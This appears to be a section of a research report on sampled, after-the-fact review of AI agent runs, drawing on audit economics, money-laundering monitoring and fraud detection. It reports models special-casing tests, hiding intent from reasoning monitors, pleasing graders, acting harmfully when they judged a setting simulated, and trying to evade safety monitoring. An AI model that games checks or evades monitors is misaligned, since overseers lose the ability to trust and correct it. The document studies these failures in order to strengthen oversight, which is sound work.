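All of these formulas require every harmful run to have some chance of selection. A company that reads a random 1% of all runs will miss most individual harms but should eventually notice a recurring one. If a company reads 99% of runs but never looks at one platform, *s* = 0 there, and the chance of catching a harmful run on that platform stays at zero however many occur.

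The contractor platforms where Anthropic's bioweapon filters and their logging were off for eleven months had this kind of gap. If one in every 100,000 of the 133 million exchanges had been misuse, a reviewer that could recognize it would have had about a 93% chance of finding an example in a random 0.2% sample. The review system that depended on the missing flags could not have found any. People can also seek out such gaps. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a malicious actor could probably have been hired at one of its contractors' firms.

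An overall coverage figure can mislead. If a company records 90% of its agents' activity and the missing tenth is random, it has no record of about a tenth of the harmful runs. It may have no record of most of them if the missing tenth consists of agents running with their permission checks switched off, as in Anthropic's deleted-jobs case. Before trusting a low sampling rate, an operator would want to know which runs could never have been sampled.

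### How much damage happens before discovery

If a harm keeps recurring, it happens an average of 1/(*sr*) times up to and including the first time review catches it, where *s* is the fraction of actions sampled and *r* is the fraction of sampled harms that reviewers recognize. With *s* at 0.2% and perfect recall, that average is 500. About one in twenty operators would have at least 1,500 harmful events by the time review caught one.

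More harm follows while the flag sits in a queue and a person works out what happened. If harmful events occur at a rate of *λ* a day and it takes *τ* days to go from the flagged event to a fix, the total is roughly

*N* = 1/(*sr*) + *λτ*

The invented company had about 100 harmful runs a week, or 14 a day. If all of them had the same cause and the fix took two days, the total would be 15 + 29 = 44 harmful runs. Doubling the sampling rate would cut the total to about 36, while halving the review time would cut it to about 29. This company would therefore do better to hire someone to clear the queue than to read more traces. With a sampling rate of 0.2%, the first term would be 750, and reading more traces would help more. The model also assumes that one catch lets the company stop every similar run, but harms with unrelated causes must each be caught separately.

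The cost depends on how many of the *N* events somebody can reverse. If a share *q* is irreversible, each irreversible event costs *H*, and each repair costs *c*, then

total damage = *N* × (*qH* + (1 − *q*)*c*)

With *q* at 10%, the company's 44 harmful runs would leave four or five permanent losses and about 40 repairs. If every event is easy to repair, even a large *N* may be tolerable. If *H* is the loss of a customer database, a single event may be too many, and no sampling rate or review speed can bring *N* below 1.

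Some harms also grow until someone discovers them. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it. That is fast for after-the-fact review, but closing the leak could not erase what people had already seen. Pramod and colleagues count a flag as late if it comes after the tool call that completes the attack, because nobody can take back stolen data.

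### Undoing what an agent did

Making more actions reversible lowers *q* and makes later review enough for more kinds of work. GoEX, a 2024 prototype from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, was built on this idea. People would judge an agent's actions after execution, and the software would either let them undo those actions or limit beforehand what the agent could damage.

Later systems borrowed more directly from databases. *POLAR* (2026) describes two. SagaLLM, from 2025, plans a compensating action for each step of a task, such as cancelling a booking, and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS saves a checkpoint before each batch of changes. A separate undo agent lists the executed actions and reverts the batch if a severity score gets worse. Before an agent acts, *POLAR* itself works out how the action could be reversed and scores how reversible it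 is. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Many rollback methods restore only the agent's own memory or a half-finished workflow. Methods that undo a payment or deletion in the outside world were rarer still.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The operator must have a full record of that state, the agent or whoever it acts for must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. They sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from tools that only read data to tools with effects that nobody can undo, such as disclosure. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, 115 fell into the last class. These are draft judgments about what the tools could do, and don't measure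 how often agents use them.

Delay can also make a reversible action partly irreversible, because the longer review takes, the more later work an undo can destroy. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, another writer then changed it, and the researchers restored the saved copy, which removed both changes. A more careful method, which compared the saved, edited and current versions, kept the later work when the two writers had changed separate paragraphs and left the decision to a person when their edits overlapped. The same problem occurred in databases, where deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look as it had before but also destroyed a row that someone had since added.

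Delaying an action before it takes effect avoids some of this, and the hosting platform in the deleted-database case now does so with some deletions. The delay turns later review into live supervision, but only if a reviewer reads the run and finishes before the delay ends. The chance of stopping a single bad deletion is still only *sr*.

After-the-fact review cannot undo an email that somebody has already opened. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a design for agent security that would save the current state before every destructive action within the operator's own systems, but ask for a person's approval before irreversible actions outside them.

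### The case for live detection, and what it costs

Partnership on AI argues that agents need live failure detection because their actions cause incidents directly, whereas a chatbot's errors usually pass through a person first. The irreversible actions it cites are ordinary: transferring money, deleting or overwriting records, and sending messages. It adds that early detection can stop one error from causing others in later steps. Because no single check catches everything, it says operators should check before an action, during it and across the whole sequence. It cites safety-critical industries as evidence that this works.

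The arithmetic supports the argument most clearly for harms that are severe the first time they occur, and less for common harms that are easy to repair, where reviewing a few hundred runs may be enough. Partnership on AI concedes that live monitoring can cost about as much as the agents themselves, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people or miss critical failures.

Monitoring agents as they run is starting to take less computing. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports that having a second model judge every step costs more than running the agent, but it also tests monitors that track simple measurements from each step and take microseconds. These caught 71% of failures with a false-alarm budget of 5%. The failures mostly disrupted the task, through loops, tool errors or drifting off the goal, for example, so the result may not apply to an agent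 that does the wrong thing without any visible disruption. Srikumar, who led the Partnership on AI report, and Nguyen note that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its live filters on model outputs from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one on whatever looked risky. They now recommend heavier monitoring for high-stakes agents and lighter monitoring elsewhere.

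False alarms are a harder problem for live monitoring, because a live alarm may stop the work. In Raghav's *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), one agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, while a small classifier read the second agent's internal activations before each output. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls, the classifier caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. But a run in which the agent kept the secret typically had 23 calls. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one in such a run would be 1 − 0.95²³, or 69%. In practice they clustered, and 59% of these runs had at least one. When Raghav raised the threshold so that only about one in twenty of these runs would have been stopped, the classifier caught only 26% of the leaking runs. Requiring a second, text-based check to agree didn't help.

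Live monitors also have to flag an attack at the right moment. The best monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested were very good at telling harmful traces from harmless ones, but every monitor did poorly at flagging the split-up attacks between the first harmful commitment and the final act. The timing of a flag usually doesn't matter in after-the-fact review, because the reviewer has the whole trace.

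Checking fewer calls reduces false alarms. If only two of the 23 calls in a run could do irreversible harm and the monitor checked just those, a 5% false positive rate would stop about 10% of harmless runs instead of 69%. The gain in a real system depends on how narrowly it can define the risky calls. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 2,158 recorded runs, with a rule that required approval for any action that was not exactly restorable, or that could send data out after the agent had read some. The rule would have paused all 29 attack actions that they could identify, compared with 18 for a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes. The whole improvement came from treating web page requests as a possible way to leak data. On harmless runs, their rule would still have required approval about 1.6 times per run, slightly more often than the simple rule. It's also hard to agree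 on which calls are irreversible. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the tool ratings with AI help, only 75 matched the original list, and most of the others were changed to a less reversible rating.

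## Whether the prospect of a later audit changes behaviour

The calculations so far assume that harm is equally common whether or not anyone will read the record. If the prospect of a review makes harm rarer, reviewing a small sample could prevent far more harm than it finds. Tax authorities have long relied on this deterrent effect, since they can audit only a small share of returns.

### The expected penalty

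The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), treats offending as a choice people make when they expect to do better by it than by spending their time on something else. That expectation depends on the chance of conviction and the size of the penalty.

Suppose a contractor runs AI agents on a client's systems and can save $1,000 a job by switching off the agents' permission checks. The client forbids this and would cancel $20,000 of future work if it found out. Write *G* for the gain, *F* for the penalty, *s* for the share of jobs the client audits and *r* for the chance that an audit recognizes the violation. The expected penalty is *srF*, so for a contractor who cares only about average profit, the violation stops paying when

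*s* > *G* / (*rF*)

If audits always recognize the violation, the threshold is 1,000/20,000, or 5% of jobs.

Audits cost money, so the client also has to decide whether to run one. Economists call this an inspection game. Suppose an audit costs the client $200, an unnoticed violation costs it $2,000, and an audit catches any violation in time to prevent the damage.

| | Client audits the job | Client does not audit |
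|---|---|---|
| Contractor leaves the checks on | Contractor $0, client −$200 | Contractor $0, client $0 |
| Contractor switches them off | Contractor −$19,000, client −$200 | Contractor +$1,000, client −$2,000 |

If the contractor always obeyed, the client would stop paying for audits, and violations would become profitable again. The only stable outcome is a mixture in which the client audits 5% of jobs and the contractor breaks the rule on 10%. At those rates, the contractor makes the same average profit whether or not it breaks the rule, and an audit is just worth its cost (10% of $2,000 is $200). Doubling the penalty would halve the audit rate but leave violations at 10%, because the violation rate depends only on the client's costs. The client does better if it can credibly commit to auditing, say, 6% of jobs whatever happens, because a violation then loses the contractor $200 on average.

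A large penalty can make up for a low audit rate. If a violation gains the contractor $1,000 and the client audits 0.2% of jobs, the penalty must exceed $500,000 to deter it. But penalties are often capped. If the contractor has only $2,000 of future work to lose, the client must audit more than half of its jobs, or more than three quarters if an audit has only a two-thirds chance of detecting a violation. If the contractor has less than $1,000 to lose, it still profits from the violation even when the client audits every job.

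Rare audits with huge penalties may also deter less than the formula implies. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, in which crime rates usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment.

### What audits did in the field

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a road with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken raised this to 100% for a randomly chosen group and told those villages before construction began. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated the cost of materials and labour, and compared it with what each village claimed to have spent.

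In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of the money for the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was slightly larger, and significant, when related works such as culverts were included. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, because the reduction was about the same in villages that the auditors visited only after construction.

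Nearly a fifth of the spending was still missing when an audit was certain, partly because audits rarely led to prosecution. The auditors found some fault in 90% of villages, but it was mostly poor paperwork, which doesn't prove theft. Village heads worried most that the auditors would read their findings aloud at a public meeting. Where the head faced an election within two years, missing spending fell to about 6%. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors didn't check.

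*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied over 40,000 taxpayers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and none of the others. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The audits and the letters both increased self-reported income. Neither affected income that employers and banks report directly to the authority, where evasion was already close to zero. Independent reporting had prevented more evasion than the threat of an audit could, which is another reason to collect agents' logs through channels that the agents can't edit.

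Brazil has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery since 2003. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities being audited for the first time with others that had the same chance of selection but had been audited before. Corruption was about 8% lower in the second group, probably because the earlier audit led mayors to expect more audits. Mayors also seem to have learned from audits nearby, since each additional audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with local media. In the paper's model, fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the overall reduction. The researchers also tested whether mayors had simply become better at hiding corruption and found no support for that.

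Another Brazilian experiment looks more like sampled review. The government warned 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, and the share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about a fifth.

Past audits did not reduce mismanagement, however. Mayors could choose to steal less, but fear of an audit did not make them more competent. Many failures by AI agents look more like mismanagement than theft. For instance, the agent in OpenAI's cleanup job seems to have guessed which machines to delete, and a higher chance of an audit might not have improved its guess.

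### Whether the theory fits an agent

The mayors and village heads knew about the audits, would still be around when the results came out, and had money, office or reputation to lose. An AI agent may meet none of these conditions.

An AI agent may not expect a review. It often starts a run with no memory of earlier ones, so it can't learn from past audits unless the operator mentions them in the prompt, stores them in the agent's memory or trains the model on them. In *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a set of experiments on cheating by coding agents, an agent remarked that the task looked like a test or benchmark in only 1 of 570 transcripts from runs without a monitoring notice. This may be an undercount, because the transcripts left out the models' private reasoning. But when OpenAI checked its own model's reasoning in simulated ordinary use, it also found almost no thoughts about monitoring.

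The consequences also come too late to affect the run under review. The developer can retrain the model or restrict its access, but the prospect of this deters misconduct in the present run only if the model cares about later ones. It's unclear whether a model has anything to lose in the sense the theory requires, since it has no salary or licence. It might in some sense want to avoid retraining, but no one can set the size of that penalty as a court sets a fine. If the penalty *F* is zero, no audit rate is high enough to deter the model.

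### How models respond to being watched

Telling a model about a review can change what it does. Ghosh gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks whose tests included one that required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The model cheated 22 times on 60 tasks, always by writing special code for the faulty test, although it could have edited the test. Ghosh then added one sentence to the instructions and ran the same tasks again.

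| Added sentence | Cheats on 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for tests | 1 |

The model did as well as before on the ordinary versions of the tasks. These results are weaker evidence for deterrence than they first appear, because the plain rule worked best and it didn't mention an audit. The sentence about an AI reviewer also said that the reviewer would look for cheating, so the model may simply have been following what it took to be an instruction not to cheat. In a further test, Ghosh falsely told the model that one of its command lines was unrecorded. If it feared detection, it would presumably have switched to that one to cheat, but it didn't in any of the four cases where it still cheated. Four cases are too few to settle the question,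 and all of these results come from one model on one kind of task.

Notices of monitoring have changed behaviour less in other experiments. In *Interactive Monitoring* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents told to pursue a harmful side task completed it in 46.0% of runs when they only expected live oversight, and in 20.7% when a monitor questioned them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested whether models would admit in their reasoning that a hint had influenced them. They did so in 20.7% of trials normally and 21.8% when told that someone was monitoring their reasoning, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), requiring or rewarding self-reports produced more of them, but the models never reported their most serious misbehaviour.

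There is more research on how models behave when they think they are being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarizes work from 2025 which found that leading models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance. The 2025 work also found that strengthening or weakening a model's internal representation of being tested changes how often it complies with harmful requests.

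The size of the effect is disputed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts one study, in which models' stated awareness of a test had little causal effect on their behaviour, with another in which such awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. The results may differ partly because models respond to the kind of test they think they are in. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the same benchmark. When the model thought a request was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. Inserting such thoughts into its reasoning usually shifted its behaviour in the same direction.

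Believing it is in a test can make a model behave worse. Anthropic built a simulation of the cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of attempts, always after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, this is weak evidence of what they would do to a system they believed was real. But an agent that mistakes real work for an exercise may take risks it would otherwise avoid, and the prospect of an audit would hardly restrain it if it thought the audit was part of the exercise.

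Observation can also make a model less candid. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the real incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

### Training on the results of review

A developer can give a review consequences by training the model on the verdicts. This training affects later runs, but it rewards the model for avoiding flags, which the model can also do without behaving well.

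Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a programming task's tests, and nothing if it fails them or a reviewer flags it for cheating. On hard tasks, honest work passes 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 points on average. Open cheating always passes the tests, but the reviewer flags 90% of it, so it earns 0.1. Hidden cheating also always passes, but the reviewer flags only 20% of it, so it earns 0.8. Training reinforces the behaviour that earns the most points, so it will suppress open cheating, but once the model discovers hidden cheating, that will replace honest work too. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to catch more than 60% of the hidden cheating.

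In a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers, a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of two systematic forms of cheating on coding tasks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. The researchers then trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning. Ghosh recounts that when this pressure was too strong, the model learned to hide its intent and continued most of its cheating, so the developer lost its best evidence of it.

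Anthropic saw a related effect in February 2026, when it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. It had apparently learned to please a grader and kept doing so on tasks where it had no reason to expect one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had caused the behaviour.

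Mistakes by the reviewer can also do damage. Anthropic found that its new after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Rewarding runs that passed those monitors during training would have reinforced that reasoning.

A model might adapt to a review programme if it is trained on text about that programme. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how safety evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on such evaluations, although their reasoning contained no mention of being tested.

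It's safer to use review to find and fix the cause of misbehaviour than to penalize flagged behaviour, because removing the reward for cheating also removes the reason to hide it. Airlines similarly use flight data to improve procedures rather than punish pilots. Anthropic took this approach in April 2026, when it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the tasks for faults such as rewarding cheating, and put them back only once they were fixed. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks to test the effects of such faults. In simulations, that model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat. A developer that does train on some verdicts can at least keep a separate reviewer whose verdicts are never used in training, to check whether the misbehaviour has stopped or only become harder to see.

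### Deterring the people who deploy agents

Deterrence theory fits the people and firms behind the agents much better than it fits the agents. People and firms remember past audits, hear about audits of others, and have jobs, contracts and money to lose. They also make many of the choices that determine how much harm an agent can do, such as which systems it can reach and whether its permission checks are on. If they are liable for the damage, they have a reason to choose carefully, even though penalties don't deter the agent.

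The limits from the contractor example still apply. A firm can't pay more than it owns, so one with few assets may find it profitable to run agents carelessly on systems where a single mistake could cost millions. Liability also depends on a record that connects the harm to whoever set up the run, and a firm that fears an audit may prefer to log little. The Brazilian results suggest that the threat of legal action would reduce deliberate shortcuts more than accidental misconfiguration.

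Some of those shortcuts are easy to detect, however. A single setting controls whether permission checks are on, and the agent software could report it automatically for every run, much as Danish employers report wages. Nearly every run could then be checked for compliance with that rule with almost no extra work, and even a small penalty would be enough to deter violations.

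## Evidence from the review of financial transactions

Banks, like companies that run many AI agents, handle far more actions than people could approve one by one, and a few of those actions do serious harm. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its later amendments require American banks to look for signs of money laundering and report any they find to the government. Most of this review happens after the money has moved.

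### From alert to police file

The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* in its case against TD Bank describes the process at a large bank. Software checks transactions against a set of rules and generates an alert when a transaction meets a rule's conditions. One rule might look for businesses that deposit unusually large amounts of cash, and another for money that leaves an account soon after it arrives. An analyst reads the alert and decides whether the activity is suspicious. If it is, the analyst refers it for further investigation or for a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that collects these reports for police and other agencies.

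Branch staff can also refer a customer to the analysts, and they can notice warning signs that never reach the software. For example, a teller can see that the person at the counter isn't the account holder. Banks must separately report every cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it looks suspicious.

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million in 2022, and 21.5 million cash reports. It doesn't count the alerts that led to the suspicious activity reports. The best figures on alerts are older and come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 large banks by their trade association. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed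 up on a median of 4% of the reports. If both rates held everywhere, about one alert in 625 would lead to a follow-up. The banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion a year on this and related compliance work.

The 4% probably understates how many reports are useful, because the association represents banks that would like lighter reporting duties and because police can use a report without contacting the bank. But European figures from the same period also look poor. According to OCCRP's *Europol Urges EU Financial Agencies to Enhance Money Laundering Investigations*, banks in the European Union reported a million suspicious transactions in 2014. Authorities investigated 10% of them and confiscated barely 1% of criminal proceeds.

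FinCEN's newer figures suggest that the reports are more useful for looking up known suspects than for finding new ones. In 88.6% of the cases that the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject appeared in at least one report from a bank or other business. Only 11.7% of their investigations began with such a report. Investigators usually search the database for a name they already have, and government users ran 63.9 million searches that year. By contrast, the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists, which include complex financial crime and public corruption, matched their subjects to at most about 20,000 suspicious activity reports, or 0.4% of the year's total. But other agencies use the reports too, and an old report can become useful years later.

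This may be why law enforcement agencies resist proposals to collect fewer reports. *Anti-Money Laundering*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, cites an estimate that doubling the dollar thresholds for reporting would have cut the number of suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018. The agencies objected that they would lose intelligence.

Nobody knows how much laundering the whole system catches. In 2024, GAO was still recommending that the government develop a consistent way to track outcomes. A bank can roughly estimate its precision from what happens to its reports, but not its recall, because when laundering goes unnoticed, there is no victim to complain about that particular transfer.

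### TD Bank

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay over $1.8 billion in penalties, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The bank had rules, analysts and a reporting process, but according to the Department of Justice's charges (2024), its software skipped 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value between January 2018 and April 2024. In total, it skipped 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion.

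The gap covered whole categories of transactions, including most cheques, transfers between accounts at TD, and the domestic electronic transfers that Americans use for wages and bills. No rule could have caught a launderer who used only these. The bank had limited its monitoring in this way by about 2011 and never systematically reviewed the decision. Employees pointed out the gap and proposed ways to close it in 2012, 2019 and 2020, without success.

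Some of the remaining rules did little. In about 2011, TD switched off several rules for detecting large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them, and left them off until late 2022. When it began monitoring Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, it added the payments to two existing rules that flagged personal accounts with more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days. Personal customers could send no more than $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so the rules covered activity that could hardly ever occur. TD executives nevertheless told their regulator that the bank was monitoring Zelle. A few planted test cases would have exposed the problem.

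Banks can also check a rule by reviewing transactions just below its threshold to see whether any should have been reported. From 2018 through 2022, TD did this for only one of its roughly 40 rules. The bank wanted compliance spending to stay flat, and more alerts would have required more analysts.

TD's tellers noticed suspicious transactions that the bank's software missed. Da Ying Sze, who later pleaded guilty, and his associates moved about $474 million through TD between January 2018 and February 2021. He carried cash into branches, sometimes more than a million dollars in a day, and deposited it in other people's accounts. One employee asked a colleague how this was not money laundering, and the colleague answered, "oh it 100% is." Sze also gave employees over $57,000 in gift cards.

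Some branches did refer Sze's group to the analysts. But the team that handled referrals was understaffed, and in August 2020 it began telling branches not to send more referrals about the same customers unless their behaviour changed or continued beyond 60 days. Several employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the activity. A senior compliance executive received regular reports that singled out the group's accounts, but didn't read them carefully because she wrongly assumed that colleagues were receiving them too.

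Some of the records were also wrong. TD's form for large cash transactions filled in the account holder's name automatically, and employees often left it unchanged when someone else brought the cash. As a result, 564 reports covering about $413 million omitted Sze. An agent log has the same fault if it names the account an agent used but not the agent or the user it acted for.

People outside the bank exposed the scheme. Bloomberg Law's *The Criminal Money Laundering Scams That Cost TD Bank Billions* (2025) recounts that by spring 2021 federal agents had been watching Sze for months. The investigation of the bank grew out of his case, according to Banking Dive. A second network, posing as a jewellery business, moved nearly $120 million in 13 months before TD filed a suspicious activity report on it. TD filed the report only after law enforcement alerted the bank. The Department of Justice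 calculated that one of the cash rules TD had switched off would have generated about 161 alerts on that network's main account.

In a third scheme, five TD employees took bribes to open accounts that launderers used to withdraw money from cash machines in Colombia. The bank's analysts had described the pattern in 2019 and recommended looking for inside help. TD made none of the recommended changes over the next eighteen months, and it didn't identify the employees until police arrested one of them in October 2023. It then helped investigators find the others. TD also went through hundreds of hours of surveillance video to supply evidence, according to *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*. A search could find the evidence once somebody knew what to look for. As part of the settlement, the banking regulator OCC (2024) ordered an independent search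 of old transactions for suspicious activity that TD had never reported.

Slow responses also did damage. After deciding to close a suspicious customer's account, TD took nearly four months on average to do it, and for much of the period only one employee handled the thousands of requests each year. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whom the bank had already decided to drop moved another $5.16 billion through their accounts, which better detection would not have prevented.

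TD is an extreme case, and most banks presumably monitor much more. But it shows that a known gap in monitoring can persist despite repeated outside inspection if the bank doesn't act on the findings. Regulators fined TD in 2013 for missing a fraud that had set off many alerts, and its own auditors and outside consultants kept finding faults in its monitoring for years afterwards.

### Why card fraud is easier to review

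Victims of card fraud usually notice it. When a cardholder disputes an unfamiliar charge, the bank can reverse the payment, and it learns that its screening missed a fraud. Over a few months, the bank can compare the disputes with its earlier flags, estimate its recall and adjust its model. Some customers overlook small charges or dispute purchases they made, so the disputes are imperfect labels. A money laundering team has no comparable source of labels, because both parties to a laundering transaction want it to go through.

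Card issuers still block suspicious purchases as they happen, because once a thief has collected the goods, refunding the cardholder leaves the merchant or the bank to pay for them. Later review is tolerable for the fraud they miss because most individual losses are small and the bank can cancel the card before many more occur.

Quick complaints can help victims recover money even from bank transfers, which are generally harder to reverse than card payments. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, for example, helps victims of online fraud recover money sent abroad. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported over $362.6 million to the programme. Its partners froze about 50% of that amount ($182.2 million) and returned about 26% ($95.5 million). Half of the frozen money came from cases in which a fraudster had used email to trick a business into making a payment.

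Those rates are far higher than Europol's 1%, but they don't measure the same thing. The programme counts only thefts reported to it, while Europol's figure covers all criminal proceeds, including those nobody reported. Much of the difference comes from that selection. The selection also makes the comparison useful, because in the programme's cases a victim has identified the payment and can say when it left the account.

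### How employers discover fraud by their own staff

Fraud by employees resembles misbehavior by an agent more closely than stolen-card fraud does, because employees have authorized access and know how the checks work. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the fraud examiners' association ACFE, analyses 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated around the world. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. External auditors found no more than 3%. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers.

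The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone discovered it and cost $104,000. Frauds that employers caught within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with over $1.1 million for those that lasted more than five years. Automated monitoring of transactions uncovered only a few percent of cases, but did so after a median of 7 months, compared with 12 for tips and 18 for external audits. This may be because monitoring catches the kinds of fraud that are easiest to spot early. Organizations with a hotline or other formal way to report fraud discovered it after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 for those without, although they probably also have better controls in general.

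These are shares of discovered frauds. The AFC's *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies Benchmarking Report* (2025) notes that some frauds remain undetected, so known losses are an imperfect measure of the total.

Most of the thieves also tampered with the evidence. They created false paper documents in 39% of cases, altered electronic documents in 28%, and made no attempt at concealment in only 11%. An auditor who relies on documents the suspect could have written has the same problem as a reviewer who relies on an agent's own account of its work.

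### What an auditor can conclude from a sample

External auditors find little employee fraud partly because they are looking for larger misstatements. Their job is to judge whether a company's accounts contain a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. They set a materiality threshold at the start and focus on the areas where a misstatement above it is most likely.

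Suppose a company's books show $50 million in payments to suppliers, and the auditor wants to be sure that false or inflated payments don't add up to more than $1.5 million. A common method treats every dollar as a separate item. The auditor picks a random starting point, selects every 500,000th dollar, and checks the invoice each of the 100 selected dollars belongs to. An invoice for $500,000 or more is certain to be in the sample, and one for $50,000 has a 10% chance.

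If all 100 are sound, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence, using the rule of thumb for clean samples, that less than 3/100 of the dollars are false. That is less than $1.5 million of the $50 million, so the auditor can accept the total. In practice, auditors usually aim for a limit somewhat below materiality, and they combine the sample with other evidence, such as tests of the company's controls.

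Suppose an employee has slipped in one fake invoice for $104,000, the median loss in the ACFE cases. The sample has about a 21% chance of including it. Even if it does, the auditor might accept a well-forged document. The audit could miss the theft and still reach the right conclusion, because $104,000 is well below the limit the auditor set.

Auditors also pick out items that look risky, such as unusually large payments or entries made just before the books closed. This is a good way to find errors, but under the international auditing standards, an auditor can't project the results from hand-picked items onto the rest of the accounts.

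A clean sample from the ledger also gives no evidence about payments that nobody entered there. To find those, auditors start from an outside record, such as a bank statement, and check that each payment on it appears in the ledger. At the end they offer "reasonable assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence that the accounts are free of material misstatement, without certifying that nobody stole anything.

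### What carries over to agent traces

The auditor's check against outside records, like matching receipts to log entries, can reveal agent activity that nobody logged. An operator can take a cloud provider's list of deleted machines and investigate any deletion that has no matching trace. In Anthropic's deleted-jobs case, this check would have led directly to the unmonitored sub-agents, even if the owners hadn't noticed that their jobs were missing. It would not have detected data copying unless the storage system separately recorded who read each file.

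Sampling by dollar amount resembles weighting runs by risk, but invoices have a stated amount, whereas someone has to guess the risk of a run. The weights are only as good as that guess. Nobody had put a value on the unsaved work on machine 6, for example, before the agent deleted it. Materiality is even harder to transfer, because a $104,000 theft may not matter to the accounts of a large company, while a single leaked password can give access to everything else.

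Some agent harms, like some financial crimes, draw complaints sooner than others. The user in OpenAI's cleanup job objected while the agent was still working, much as a cardholder disputes a charge. An agent that copies confidential files and leaves the originals in place is more like a money launderer, because nobody notices anything missing. An operator can more safely rely on later review for harms that people notice and report, but should not take a lack of complaints as evidence about hidden ones.

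Complaints may also become rarer as agents do more of the work. Employees supply more than half of the tips about occupational fraud, and tellers were the first to recognize what Sze was doing. A team of agents working overnight has no human coworkers to notice misconduct. Operators could give the remaining witnesses, such as customers and owners of shared systems, an easy way to report odd behaviour, and should not discourage repeat reports, as TD did.

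Agent developers can find out what happened much more easily than banks can. An agent's trace normally contains the instruction it was given, whereas a bank sees only that money moved and may never learn why. Developers can also rerun a task in a copy of the environment to see what a command does. They can measure a reviewer's recall with planted test cases, at least for the harms they have thought of, much as a bank can test its rules with invented payments.

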